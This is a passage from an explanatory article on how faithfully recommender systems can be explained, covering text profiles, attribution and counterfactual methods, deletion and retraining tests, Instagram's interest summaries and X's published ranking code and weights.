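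The version with both inputs has the best grade, but its explanations may come mostly from the titles. Lei and colleagues suspect that it sometimes relies too much on the text and too little on the embeddings. We could test this by keeping Gus's film titles in the prompt but inserting the embedding of someone who loves documentaries. If the explanation still describes Gus, it came from the titles.

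### Predicting the rankings from the text

Someone who has only a faithful description should also be able to predict what the recommender will do. Lei and colleagues trained a small language model to predict SASRec's scores from the explanations. On video game products, the mean squared error was 1.28 with explanations from the version that had both inputs and 3.70 with explanations from the untrained model. But the trained version's explanations typically open with "yes" or "no", so the verdict alone may account for much of the improvement. A stricter test would remove the verdict, or use the explanation to predict the scores of other items.

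ELM's test does use other items. A separate text model ranks a set of films by how well they match the generated profile, and the researchers compare this ranking with the user's actual ratings. This measures how well the profile describes the user, which isn't quite the same as how well it describes the recommender. If the recommender wrongly predicts that Gus will hate *Braveheart*, a faithful profile should lead the text model to rank the film near the bottom, even though Gus would disagree.

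Tennenholtz and colleagues did compare profiles with the recommender's own predictions when they moved user embeddings along concept activation vectors, for example towards funnier films, and generated new profiles. The rankings based on these profiles still matched the recommender's predictions for the altered users, which is the best evidence that ELM's text follows the embedding. The match improved as they moved users further. The researchers suggest that extreme users are easier to predict because they want almost nothing but funny films. If so, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better description.

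### Turning the text back into a vector

ELM's other measure is the cosine similarity between the original embedding and an embedding of the generated text. In the film tasks, the similarity was usually around 0.9. It was still 0.86 for texts about what two films have in common, although human raters scored these texts at only about 0.4 out of 1.

Natural language autoencoders, a more recent method for language models, are trained on this round trip. One model describes a vector, and another reconstructs it from the description. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the vector. If the first model describes every horror fan as a fan of westerns and every western fan as a fan of horror, the second can learn to reverse the swap and reconstruct every vector perfectly from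 false descriptions. ELM is less vulnerable to this because it uses a fixed text encoder to turn the description back into a vector, but the raters' low scores show that a description can still be poor when the similarity is high.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) measures the reconstruction's similarity to mismatched vectors as a baseline. A similarity of 0.9 to the right film's vector would mean little if the similarity to a wrong film's vector were 0.85. The paper also tests each claim in the text separately. To check the claim that a user likes horror, one can reverse only that claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. Changing other claims as well can make the text look several times better grounded than it is.

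Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, split the task between two models. One recovers the source text from the vector, and a separate, frozen model answers questions about the recovered text. For a recommender, the first model would recover the viewing history, which an analyst could check against the log before trusting any answers based on it. But those answers would be about the history rather than how the recommender uses it.

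### Single words instead of prose

*FACE* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes users and items with single words, which leaves less room to make things up. It splits an embedding into several parts, matches each part to words from a language model's vocabulary, and trains a decoder to rebuild the embedding from the matches. It doesn't change the language model.

The words are still only a partial translation. FACE represents each part as a sum of several word vectors but uses only the first word as the description, so the decoder receives information that the description leaves out. The training also pulls the words towards summaries that a language model wrote from titles, product descriptions and reviews. If FACE describes a reader of novels as "gothic", the word may reflect those summaries as much as the recommender's grouping of books.

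The prompt can also shape a language model's descriptions. In *From latent factors to language* (2025), a language model names the user types of a matrix factorization model, much as Stark described his stereotypes. The prompt states that overly similar descriptions mean the language model has not distinguished the types enough. This instruction makes the list more useful to readers, but it also makes the language model more likely to look for differences between two types that are nearly the same.

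### Instagram's "Your Algorithm"

Platforms have begun to show users similar summaries. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced "Your Algorithm", a feature that displays an AI-generated summary of a user's interests and a list of topics. Hypebeast's *Instagram Launches “Your Algorithm” Controls for Reels* (2025) gives an example: "Lately you've been into creativity, sports hype, fitness motivation, and skateboarding." The feature was first announced for Reels, Instagram's short videos, in the United States. Instagram extended it to Explore in April 2026 and to the main feed in June 2026, and offers it worldwide in English.

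Users can ask for more or less of a topic or add a new one. According to Instagram, this changes their recommendations in the feed, Reels and Explore, though its announcement gives no figures on how much. Since June 2026, posts recommended because of a listed interest carry a label such as "From Running". If the labels are accurate, the list helps select at least some posts.

But this doesn't show that the original summary describes the ranking model. Instagram first described the list as topics it thinks the user is interested in, and later as topics "influencing the posts and recommendations you see". The later claim is stronger, but Instagram doesn't explain in the announcement how it produces the summary. It could derive the summary from the ranking model's numbers or have a language model list the subjects of recently watched videos. Both methods might produce "fitness motivation" and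 "skateboarding" for the same person.

An edit can't distinguish these possibilities either, because it adds new information. If someone adds "running" and then sees more posts about running, the system has responded to the request, regardless of what the ranking model had encoded before. Meta's *User Control*, a page on the company's transparency site, describes the feature as a way to input preferences.

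The connection is clearer when a recommender works from a written profile. In the system tested in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), users can delete a dislike that the system inferred by mistake, and the recommender then uses the corrected text. Because the profile is the model's input, there is no need to check whether it matches a hidden representation of the user, but how the model uses the text is still an open question.

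One could test Instagram's summary by having a language model write another from the user's viewing log alone. If the two were equally good at predicting which posts Instagram ranks highly, Instagram's summary would reveal nothing about the ranking model that the log didn't. Even an accurate list of topics would leave out much of what determines a ranking. For example, it wouldn't explain why one running video ranks above another for a user who likes running. That may depend on the predicted chance of a like or on the weight Instagram gives to likes.

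## Why did the model rank this item for this user?

Explaining why one running video ranks above another requires comparing their scores. Suppose a user has watched films A, B and C, and a recommender scores each of two new films, X and Y, by adding up what A, B and C contribute to it.

| Watched film | Adds to X | Adds to Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | +0.25 |
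| C | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Total | 0.90 | 0.80 | +0.10 |

X ranks first, and A contributes most to its score, but "because you watched A" doesn't explain why X ranks above Y, since A contributes just as much to Y's score. Without A, X would still lead, by 0.4 to 0.3. Without B, however, Y would lead, by 0.75 to 0.6. C raises X's score but narrows its lead, because it raises Y's score more. Without C, X's lead would grow from 0.1 to 0.25.

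So A best explains why X scored highly, and B best explains why X beat Y. The answer can change again if we compare X with another film. If A added nothing to that film's score, A might well be the main reason X ranks above it.

In a linear item-to-item model such as EASE, an analyst can read from the weights how much each film in the user's history contributed to the recommended item's score. In a neural network, the effect of one film depends on what else is in the history, so the analyst has to estimate it, usually by running the model on altered histories.

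### Local surrogates

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex one for inputs close to the case of interest. LIME is a general method for building one, and LIME-RS adapts it to recommenders. To explain X's score, an analyst would:

1. Make many copies of the user's history, each with some films removed at random.
2. Run the recommender on every copy and record X's score.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which films are present, giving more weight to copies that are close to the real history.
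4. Read each film's weight as its contribution.

For the user above, this gives exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, because the recommender is additive. Now suppose that B and C are both romances, and that a different recommender gives X a score of 0.6 if the history contains one or both of them, and 0 if it contains neither. The real history and the copies that lack only one romance all give X a score of 0.6, so a surrogate fitted to these gives both films a weight of zero. If we add a copy with neither romance and count all four cases equally, each film gets a weight of 0.3. The explanation therefore depends on how much the copies differ from the real history.

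In *An analysis of local explanation with LIME-RS*, Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2022) tested LIME-RS, which samples other films instead of altering the user's history and explains each recommendation with a ranked list of genres. They applied it to two content-based recommenders, a nearest-neighbour method and a vector space model. For each user, they explained the top recommendation ten times, changing only the random sample.

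On a million MovieLens ratings, the most common top genre appeared in about 90% of the ten runs for both recommenders. The explanations were less stable further down the list. The most common fifth-place genre appeared in 57% of runs for the nearest-neighbour method and 78% for the vector space model.

Anelli and colleagues also checked whether the top genre in each explanation was one of the recommended film's own genres. On MovieLens, the film didn't have that genre in 28% of explanations for the nearest-neighbour method and 54% for the vector space model. On Yahoo's film ratings, the figures were 36% and 10%. The researchers conclude that LIME-RS depends strongly on the model it explains, and these figures suggest that it depends on the dataset too. Getting the same explanation every time is also a weak check, since the vector space model's explanations were stable on MovieLens but more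 than half had a top genre that the film didn't have.

A genre may fit the film and still be the wrong explanation. If a film is both a comedy and a war film, the surrogate could list comedy when the recommender ranked the film highly because it is a war film. Comparing the explanation with the film's genres wouldn't reveal the error.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. To apply them here, one adds the watched films to an empty history one at a time, notes how much X's score changes with each, and averages over every possible order:

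value of film i = average over all orders of [score(films before i, plus i) − score(films before i)]

Suppose a user's history includes two romances, B and C, and either one is enough to raise item X's score from 0 to 0.6. B's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to X's score over all the orders in which the items in the history could be added. B comes before C in half of the orders and adds 0.6. In the other half it adds nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.3, and so is C's. The Shapley values of all the items in the history always add up to the difference between X's score with the full history and its score with an empty one. SHAP is a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values.

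That is a reasonable way to divide the credit, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the user had not watched B. Three recommenders can respond differently when one of the two romances is missing, even if the romances have the same Shapley values in all three.

| Recommender | X's score with no romance | With one | With both | Shapley value of each | Change if one is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
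| Romances add up | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| One is enough | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Two are too many | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.2 |

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result about this kind of problem for attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the change in the model's output from some baseline, such as an empty history. It is linear if adding two models' outputs together also adds their attributions. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which follows the model's gradients from a baseline to the real input. The result also requires the class of possible models to be "moderately rich", a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

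Under these conditions, attributions can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves. This applies to several common uses, such as describing the model's behaviour near one input, finding spurious features, and working out what a person could change to get a different outcome. The methods don't always fail, though. If we know that a recommender is additive, for example, a film's contribution is exactly the change in the model's output when we remove that film.

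Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first, then running the model repeatedly to answer it. If the question is whether X would still rank above Y without B, one can remove B and rank the films again. This is often practical. *From Top-1 to Top-K* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of MovieLens in which the average user has 95 films. For a user with that many, removing each film in turn takes 95 runs, and removing every pair takes 4,465. Calculating exact Shapley values directly would take a run for every possible subset, or about 4 × 10²⁸ runs, so analysts estimate them from samples.

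### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest set of past actions whose removal changes the result. In the opening example, that set is B alone, because Y would have ranked first if the user had not watched B. When either of two romances is enough to keep X on top, the set contains both, and an analyst who removed one film at a time would miss it.

Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual explanation by removing the films it names and ranking again. But there may be more than one such explanation. If removing either B or another film would put Y first, an explanation that names only one of them is correct but incomplete.

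Long histories contain too many possible sets to try them all, so researchers have developed shortcuts. PRINCE treats users and items as a network and uses random walks through it to find a small set of actions. ACCENT builds the set step by step, checking how each removal affects the gap between the recommended item and its competitors. LXR trains a second neural network to give every past item an importance score between 0 and 1. *A Counterfactual Framework for Learning and Evaluating Explanations for Recommender Systems* (2024), which introduced LXR, presents it as suitable for any recommender for which gradients can be calculated. *Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation* (2021) changes the recommended item instead of the history, looking for the smallest change to the item's aspects, such as a phone's battery life, that would alter the recommendation.

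Nguyen and colleagues retested eleven methods under common rules. They tested three of the methods on a matrix factorization model by taking each item in a user's top three and measuring how often the removals chosen by the method pushed it out.

| Method | MovieLens: success | Items removed | Yahoo: success | Items removed | Amazon: success | Items removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXR | 81% | 11.2 | 71% | 2.5 | 74% | 1.8 |
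| ACCENT | 18% | 1.0 | 27% | 0.9 | 26% | 0.5 |
| PRINCE | 14% | 10.3 | 17% | 4.0 | 21% | 0.4 |

LXR succeeds much more often but usually removes more items. Nguyen and colleagues turned its scores into an explanation by selecting every item with an importance above 0.5, which doesn't necessarily give the smallest set that works. Eleven films are about 12% of the average MovieLens history and a lot for a person to take in. On Amazon, where the average user had 5.5 purchases, LXR removed about a third of them.

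Removing a third of a user's history may change the recommendations no matter which items are removed. Another test by Nguyen and colleagues helps check for this. They removed a tenth of the history at a time, once starting with the items a method rated most important and once starting with the least important. If the importance scores are good, the recommended item should drop out early when the most important items are removed first, and late when the least important are.

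On MovieLens, LXR passed this test easily. The recommended film was still in the top three at 13% of the steps when the films LXR scored as most important were removed first, and at 50% when they were removed last. On Amazon, the figures for LIME-RS were 14.7% and 15.0%, so its importance scores were almost useless. ACCENT's figures were 14.9% and 14.5%, so removing the items it scored as most important first worked slightly worse than removing them last. The Amazon histories are so short that removing nearly any item is enough to push the recommended item out of the top three.

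Some recommenders use the whole network of users and items when they rank, so one can also test the effect of removing other people's actions. Nguyen and colleagues adapted several explanation methods for general graph networks to these recommenders. The two that changed the recommendations most often, CF² and C2Explainer, sometimes removed tens of thousands of interactions from the MovieLens and Yahoo data. The MovieLens set has only 575,128 interactions, so removing that many damages the recommender more than it explains the ranking.

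### Can a short explanation be faithful?

A platform that explains a recommendation usually names only one or two past items. Baklanov, Bogina and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Fidelity Metrics for Explainable Recommendations*, argue that tests should use explanations of a fixed, short length. A test that removes 10% of each user's history might remove two films for one user and fifty for another. They also criticise earlier tests for averaging over the whole history and for mixing items that support a recommendation with items that count against it.

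Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*, ran both kinds of test on ten methods. In the fixed-length test, they removed the two, three or four past items that a method rated most important and checked whether the user's top recommendation stayed in the top five. Even for the best method, the recommendation usually stayed in the top five after two removals.

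| Recommender | MovieLens, 2 removed | MovieLens, 4 removed | Yahoo, 2 removed | Yahoo, 4 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 97.5% | 91.1% | 72.2% | 45.8% |
| Variational autoencoder | 90.3% | 68.7% | 74.0% | 49.8% |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 86.4% | 63.7% | 68.6% | 45.5% |

"Because you watched these two films" is rarely true in the sense that the recommendation would have dropped out of the top five if the user hadn't watched them. This isn't necessarily the fault of the explanation methods. If a recommendation depends on small contributions from dozens of films, no pair can explain it, and one could confirm this for a given user by trying every pair. An accurate explanation might then be that the recommended film resembles much of what the user watches.

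In Nguyen and colleagues' test with MovieLens and matrix factorization, ACCENT removed about one film and succeeded 18% of the time. In Barkan and colleagues' test, it removed two and succeeded 0.6% of the time. Much of this difference is probably due to which items were explained. Barkan and colleagues explained only the top item, which has to fall five positions to leave the top five. Nguyen and colleagues also explained the items in second and third place, and the item in third place has to fall only one position to leave the top three.

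SPINRec, Barkan and colleagues' own method, does best in the table. It starts from another user's history and moves in small steps towards the history of the user in question, adding up how much each film changes the score along the way. A recommender can also learn from what people leave out, but starting from an empty history would give no credit to films the user has not watched, because they stay at zero throughout. SPINRec repeats the calculation from several starting histories (about ten are enough) and keeps the explanation that does best on a faithfulness metric.

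SPINRec's better score is less impressive because the other methods did not get ten attempts. In a test that removes items step by step from MovieLens histories, with the autoencoder as the recommender, SPINRec scored 0.189, where lower is better. Without the sampling, it scored 0.236, almost the same as the older method FIA, which scored 0.234. LXR has a similar advantage because its developers trained it to do well on deletion tests. That is fine if we want to know what would happen after a deletion, but it means deletion scores aren't an independent check on either method.

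In the step-by-step test, SHAP did worse than ranking the user's past items by their similarity to the recommended one, with all three recommenders and on both MovieLens and Yahoo. However, Barkan and colleagues used a version that estimates Shapley values from a small number of clusters. Another approximation, DeepSHAP, did much better, so SHAP's poor results may be due more to the rough estimates than to Shapley values themselves.

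### Deleting a record and retraining

All of these tests change the model's input and leave its parameters alone. They work for a recommender like SASRec, but not for ordinary matrix factorization, which stores Gus's embedding as a parameter, so deleting a film from his record has no effect until someone retrains the model. Barkan and colleagues avoided this problem by using a variant that computes the embedding from the user's history.

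Deleting a record and then retraining shows what the model learned from that record. Suppose B adds 0.3 to X's score because 200 other people watched both films. There are then three deletions to compare:

- If we delete B from our user's history and keep the model as it is, Y ranks first.
- If we delete our user's record of B from the training data, retrain, and still give the new model the full history, B's effect on X hardly changes. X stays first.
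- If we delete the other 200 people's records of B and retrain, B may stop adding anything to X. Y then ranks first, although our user's history is the same as before.

The model can rank item X first both because this user watched item B and because 200 other users did. A platform that tells the user only about B leaves out the other users, whose behaviour shaped what the model learned about B.

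Retraining a large model for every record is expensive, so researchers often estimate the result with influence functions. With n training records, ∇L for the gradient of the loss on one record, and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, removing that record changes the parameters by about

(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L

For example, suppose a film has five ratings, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1, and a model predicts their average, 3.4. If the loss is half the squared error, the formula estimates that removing the 1 would raise the prediction to 3.88, when it would actually rise to 4. With a thousand ratings the error would be negligible. The effect of removing a rating is harder to estimate for a neural network, because retraining can lead to quite different parameters.

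FIA and ACCENT both use influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if the model were retrained without a given training example. Nguyen et al. and Barkan et al. instead tested them by deleting items without retraining. This mismatch may partly explain ACCENT's low scores, but it can't fully explain them, because FIA was among the best methods in Barkan et al.'s tests.

In *Model-agnostic post-hoc explainability for recommender systems*, Arévalo and Salmeron (2025) removed one user or film at a time from a small MovieLens set of 943 users and 1,682 films, retrained a neural recommender in full each time, and measured how its accuracy changed. The number of ratings was a poor guide to influence. The most helpful film had eight ratings, while one of the five most harmful had 128.

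Arévalo and Salmeron then removed the ten most harmful users together. All seven measures of accuracy improved, and precision among the top recommendations rose by 17%. Removing the ten most helpful users lowered mean average precision, the measure they had used to select those users, by 2.7%. But it also raised NDCG by about 3%, which suggests that changes of this size may be noise. Training a neural network twice on the same data can give somewhat different results, and they report no repeated runs to show how much their results vary.

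The evaluation may also exaggerate the gains. Arévalo and Salmeron removed users before splitting the data into training and test sets, so the test set excluded them too. Leaving out people whose tastes are hard to predict raises the average even if the model gets no better for the remaining users. If the recommender had found nothing that the ten harmful users liked, removing them from the test would alone raise the average by about 1%. That is a noticeable part of the 2.9% rise in mean average precision but only a small part of the 17%.

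In a matrix factorization model trained on the same ratings, the most helpful user was a different person. Arévalo and Salmeron take the two experiments as evidence that the method works across models. The models may have learned from different people, but noise could also explain the difference.

The study measures accuracy across all users, so it doesn't explain any single ranking. One could adapt it by recording X's position for our user before and after each retraining, but would also need to retrain several times with nothing deleted. If X loses first place in three of ten such runs, then losing it after a deletion is weak evidence that the deletion was the cause.

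Computing time is the other obstacle, since even this small dataset required more than 2,600 retrainings. Salmeron and Arévalo (2026), in *Spectral Biclustering-Driven Scalability for Post-Hoc Explainability in Recommender Systems*, sort users and items into groups and delete whole blocks, such as one group's ratings of one kind of film. Five groups of each would give only 25 blocks to test. They found that recommendations near the top of the list were often more sensitive to particular blocks than those lower down. They acknowledge that the explanations depend on how one draws the blocks, and a block is also a much vaguer explanation than a film the user remembers watching.

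### Plausible rationales

One can look for any good reason why the item might suit the user, without investigating the model. Shmaryahu, Shani and Shapira (2020), in *Post-hoc Explanations for Complex Model Recommendations using Simple Methods*, did this with two complex film recommenders, a matrix factorization model and an autoencoder. They also ran six simple methods, each with a natural explanation. One looks for films with the same actors, director or genres as a film the user likes, and another looks for films that share an audience with it. When a simple method also gave the recommended film a high score, they could offer that method's explanation to the user. They had at least one such explanation, other than "this movie is popular", for 65% of the recommendations.

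These rationales are plausible, but Shmaryahu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show how the complex model reached its choice. In the opening example, "many people who like A also like X" could be true, and could even identify the largest contribution to X's score, without explaining why X beat Y. The simple method would also produce the same reason if the complex model had ignored A altogether.

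A group of 207 people, mostly engineering students, rated the rationales from 1 to 5. Explanations based on a shared audience averaged 3.83, and those based on actors, directors and genres shared with one film the user had liked averaged 3.74. But the sentence "Our system predicts that this movie is a good match for you" averaged 3.66, although it gives no reason. Users' ratings are therefore a poor test of whether explanations are informative, let alone faithful.

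It's also unclear whether the rationales changed anyone's opinion of the films. Participants who saw an explanation based on features shared with one film they liked rated the recommended film 4.41 on average, compared with 4.40 when such an explanation was available but not shown. Films that none of the simple methods could explain averaged 3.55. The 4.41 average comes from only 39 ratings, but the pattern suggests people liked these films because the films suited them, whether or not they saw the explanation.

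A rationale can still help someone decide whether to watch a film, because a shared director is worth knowing about regardless of what the model computed. In the survey afterwards, 71% said explanations help them understand a recommendation and may influence their decision. Agreement between a simple method and a complex one is also a sign that the recommendation is good, so a platform could use that agreement to choose which films to show, even if it never displayed the rationale.

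Participants also said that an explanation should be easy to understand, accurate, convincing and short. The only property they did not consider important was a full account of how the recommender works. That makes sense for people choosing a film, but the Netflix users who suspected that the service chose thumbnails by race wanted to know how it chose them. Telling them "you liked other films with this actor" would not have helped, because that could be true whether or not the model was using race.

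## What can outsiders learn from published code and weights?

Removing a post from someone's history and ranking again requires the model, which outsiders rarely have. X, formerly Twitter, is a partial exception. It is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommender, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Its releases contain different mixes of code, action weights and trained parameters.

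### The 2023 release

Twitter published part of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. The code showed how the stages fitted together. A service called Home Mixer gathered candidate posts from several sources, and a neural network called the heavy ranker scored them. X's later list of components also includes visibility filters, which remove or downrank posts for reasons ranging from legal compliance to protecting revenue.

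Readers soon found labels in the code such as "author_is_elon", "author_is_democrat" and "author_is_republican". Fortune (2023) quoted a critic of the release who thought the explanation was probably boring. The labels show that Twitter's software could tell these authors apart, but not that it ranked their posts differently. To check, a reader would have to follow each label through the code and see whether it affects a score. A learned model can likewise encode a trait without using it, though here a programmer had named the trait.

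CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, noted that the release omitted the data, and that key parameters, feature sets and model weights were missing or abstracted. A reader could learn that the heavy ranker predicted 15 kinds of engagement, but not why it predicted that a given user would like a given post.

Twitter did publish the action weights, in separate documentation. landian.news' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply, and the *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a website about the release, has the same values for likes and replies. Suppose the model gives post A a 10% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply, and gives post B 2% and 0.8%. Counting only these two actions:

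A = (0.5 × 0.10) + (13.5 × 0.002) = 0.077

B = (0.5 × 0.02) + (13.5 × 0.008) = 0.118

The user is five times as likely to like A, but B ranks higher.

The documentation also changed. In CSMaP's early reading, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and landian.news reports that Twitter later replaced the original weights. If both are right, Twitter halved the value of a reply. Anyone who interprets published weights therefore has to know when they applied.

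### A ranker based on Grok

X published a rebuilt system in January 2026 and updated it on 15 May. PPC Land reported that Elon Musk, who owns X, had promised monthly releases with notes explaining the changes.

xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the guide to the May code from Musk's AI company, describes the new ranker, Phoenix. One part of the system fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another finds posts from other accounts by turning the user and every post into embeddings and choosing the posts whose embeddings have the highest dot products with the user's. A transformer then uses the user's past actions to predict fifteen actions for each candidate post. These include likes, replies, reposts and time spent on the post, as well as four negative actions (marking a post "not interested", blocking, muting and reporting). A weighted sum of the predictions gives each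 post its score.

xAI says that it ported Phoenix's transformer code from Grok-1, an open language model, and adapted it for recommendation. Calling Phoenix "Grok-based" can wrongly suggest that the Grok chatbot reads each post and decides who should see it. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* predicts that the investigation will reveal how much of the bias in newer Grok systems appears in Phoenix's scores. Similar code does not by itself pass on what a model has learned, but the bias could carry over if X started from Grok's trained parameters or gave Phoenix Grok's judgements as inputs.

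Grok could also affect the feed outside the ranker, so reading Phoenix's code alone can't settle what role it plays in prioritising posts. The May release includes Grox, a service that sorts posts into categories and looks for spam and rule violations. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, a comment from a German media research institute, says Grok's role in prioritising posts is unclear.

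xAI also claims to have removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is an input that a person designed, such as the number of times a user has liked an author's posts in the past month. The 2023 system had hundreds, according to helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*. Phoenix instead learns from the sequence of actions itself.

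xAI explains that its claim covers only features for judging whether content is relevant. The same release has hand-written steps that lower the scores of repeated posts by one author and adjust the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The weighted sum also remains, as the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale points out.

The May release did not include the values of the weights. Roberg found in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile* that the code refers to more than sixty named settings, including FAVORITE_WEIGHT and REPORT_WEIGHT, but that the module that should contain them is missing. According to the guide, reports have a negative weight, but its size is not given. In our example, B outranks A only if the weight of a reply is more than about 13 times that of a like, so nobody could tell from the May code which post would come first.

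John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the January code was a "redacted" version of the algorithm. He worried that such releases make people think they can use them for auditing or oversight when they can't.

### What the small model could show

The May release included trained parameters for a small version of Phoenix with embeddings of 256 numbers, four attention heads and two layers. The download is about 3 GB and lets anyone run retrieval and ranking from start to finish. Machine Learning At Scale calls this version a toy and guesses that the production model is about ten times larger in every respect. In *Phoenix*, its notes on the model's code, xAI describes the code as representative of its internal model apart from specific scaling optimisations.

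The published weights let outsiders use probes, interventions and deletion tests on parameters that X trained. These tests are easier because Phoenix scores each candidate post using the user's history but not the other candidates in the batch. If an analyst removes one like from the history and the gap between two posts' scores changes, the removal must have caused the change.

The way Phoenix looks up embeddings also makes probing harder. It uses several hash functions, which convert a user's or post's ID into positions in a table, so two unrelated users can share an entry. A probe trained on a single entry might therefore mix up several people. It would be better to probe the combined vector that the model computes for each user.

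If a probe recovered users' political positions from the small model, this would show that its training records contain enough information for a model of this design to encode politics. If X trained the production model on the same kind of records, that larger model would probably encode politics too. A failed probe would be weaker evidence, because a two-layer network may lack the capacity to represent something that a larger one can.

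The details would transfer less well. Training a model of a different size gives embeddings with different axes, so a political direction from the small model would mean nothing in the large one. Erasing each model's own political direction could also change a feed by different amounts. The published weights stay fixed while X can keep training the production model, so any match between them may weaken over time.

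The data matters more than the code here, as the Knight First Amendment Institute argued about the 2023 release. Models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave more alike than models trained on different data with the same algorithm, because models learn patterns of behaviour from the data. If so, the small model may reveal more about X's recommender than a full-sized Phoenix that outsiders train on their own data.

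Researchers would still need data from users, because the code contains neither their histories nor their known traits. Volunteers like those in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's study could contribute their likes, replies and reposts.

### The weights return

On 13 August 2026 X published a release with 10 to 15 times as much code as before. Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that it included the weights this time. X held back the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying that spammers could use them to avoid detection. It also did not publish the trained parameters of the production ranker.

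*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code, lists a weight of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a link. The reply weight gets a bonus of 15 if the post is original, rather than a reply or repost, and the user and its author follow each other. The model now predicts about sixty quantities for each post. With the predictions for two posts held fixed, the weights change their order twice.

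| Weights | Like | Reply | Post A | Post B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, CSMaP's early reading | 0.5 | 27 | 0.104 | 0.226 | B |
| 2023, updated | 0.5 | 13.5 | 0.077 | 0.118 | B |
| August 2026 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.060 | 0.050 | A |
| August 2026, both authors are mutual follows | 0.5 | 20 | 0.090 | 0.170 | B |

In reality the predictions would change too, because the 2023 and 2026 systems use different models.

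Such weights multiply the model's predicted probabilities of what one viewer will do, not counts of what other people have done. They are easy to misread. A claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes, because the weight is −234 for a report and 0.5 for a like. In fact, if the model gives a viewer a 0.01% chance of reporting a post, that lowers the score by 0.023, enough to cancel a 4.7% chance of a like. Reports are rare, so a small weight on them would hardly ever affect a ranking. Many real reports could still lower a post's score indirectly, if the model learns from them to predict more reports.

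The code also shows that after summing a post's score, X multiplies it by 0.75 if the post comes from an account the user doesn't follow, or if it is a reply or repost from an account the user does follow. Suppose post A comes from a stranger and post B is an original post by someone the user follows who doesn't follow them back. Under the August weights, A's score drops from 0.060 to 0.045, which puts it below B's 0.050.

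Another rule reduces the scores of several posts by the same author. The first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, with a minimum of 25%. These figures fit the formula

multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ

where n is the number of the author's posts already ranked higher. A fourth post that scores 0.20 before the rule would have about 0.07 after it.

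Reading the code can uncover rules that nobody would think to look for in a model. For example, the August code has a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that removes certain posts from recommendations to comply with electoral law.

It is less clear whether X runs exactly what it publishes. Before the August release, Musk promised to open the whole codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to check that the running system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). According to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026), X says that it gave outside researchers early access and that they trained and ran Phoenix independently. This shows that the code works, but confirming that it is the code behind the feed would require comparing its scores with the live system's scores for the same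 users and posts at the same time. The live system's settings could also differ from the published defaults, because the August code contains several features that are switched off by default and that an operator could switch on.

X also introduced a page called "Under the Hood", which shows a randomly selected group of users the labels that may limit the reach of their accounts or posts. They can check these labels against the published rules, but can't use them to find out why the model predicted little interest in an unlabeled post.

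### Which questions the code can answer

We can tell from the 0.75 multiplier in the code whether X favours posts from people a user follows, and from the action weights whether a likely reply counts for more than a likely like. Neither will help much if we want to know whether the feed gives left-wing users fewer posts by right-wing authors, because that depends mostly on what the network predicts for those users and posts.

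In 2023 a reader could at least search the code for "democrat". A similar search of Phoenix's code might find nothing even if the model encoded users' politics as clearly as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's reconstruction did. A reader could also look up the definition of a hand-engineered feature, such as one that counted likes for an author, but there are no definitions to read for whatever Phoenix has learned in place of those features.

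The 2023 and 2026 systems differ in degree, since the heavy ranker was already a neural network in 2023 and X still uses many hand-written rules in 2026. But the more one learned network determines the feed, the more explaining the feed depends on that network's parameters, and X has published parameters only for the small model.

Outsiders can also study what the feed serves without looking inside the model. One such study of 715 Americans, reported by 404 Media (2026), found more ragebait in the feeds of self-described Democrats, but the exact reason was unclear. Phoenix might have encoded party allegiance, or it might only have learned that these users reply to posts that make them angry.

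### What EU law requires platforms to explain

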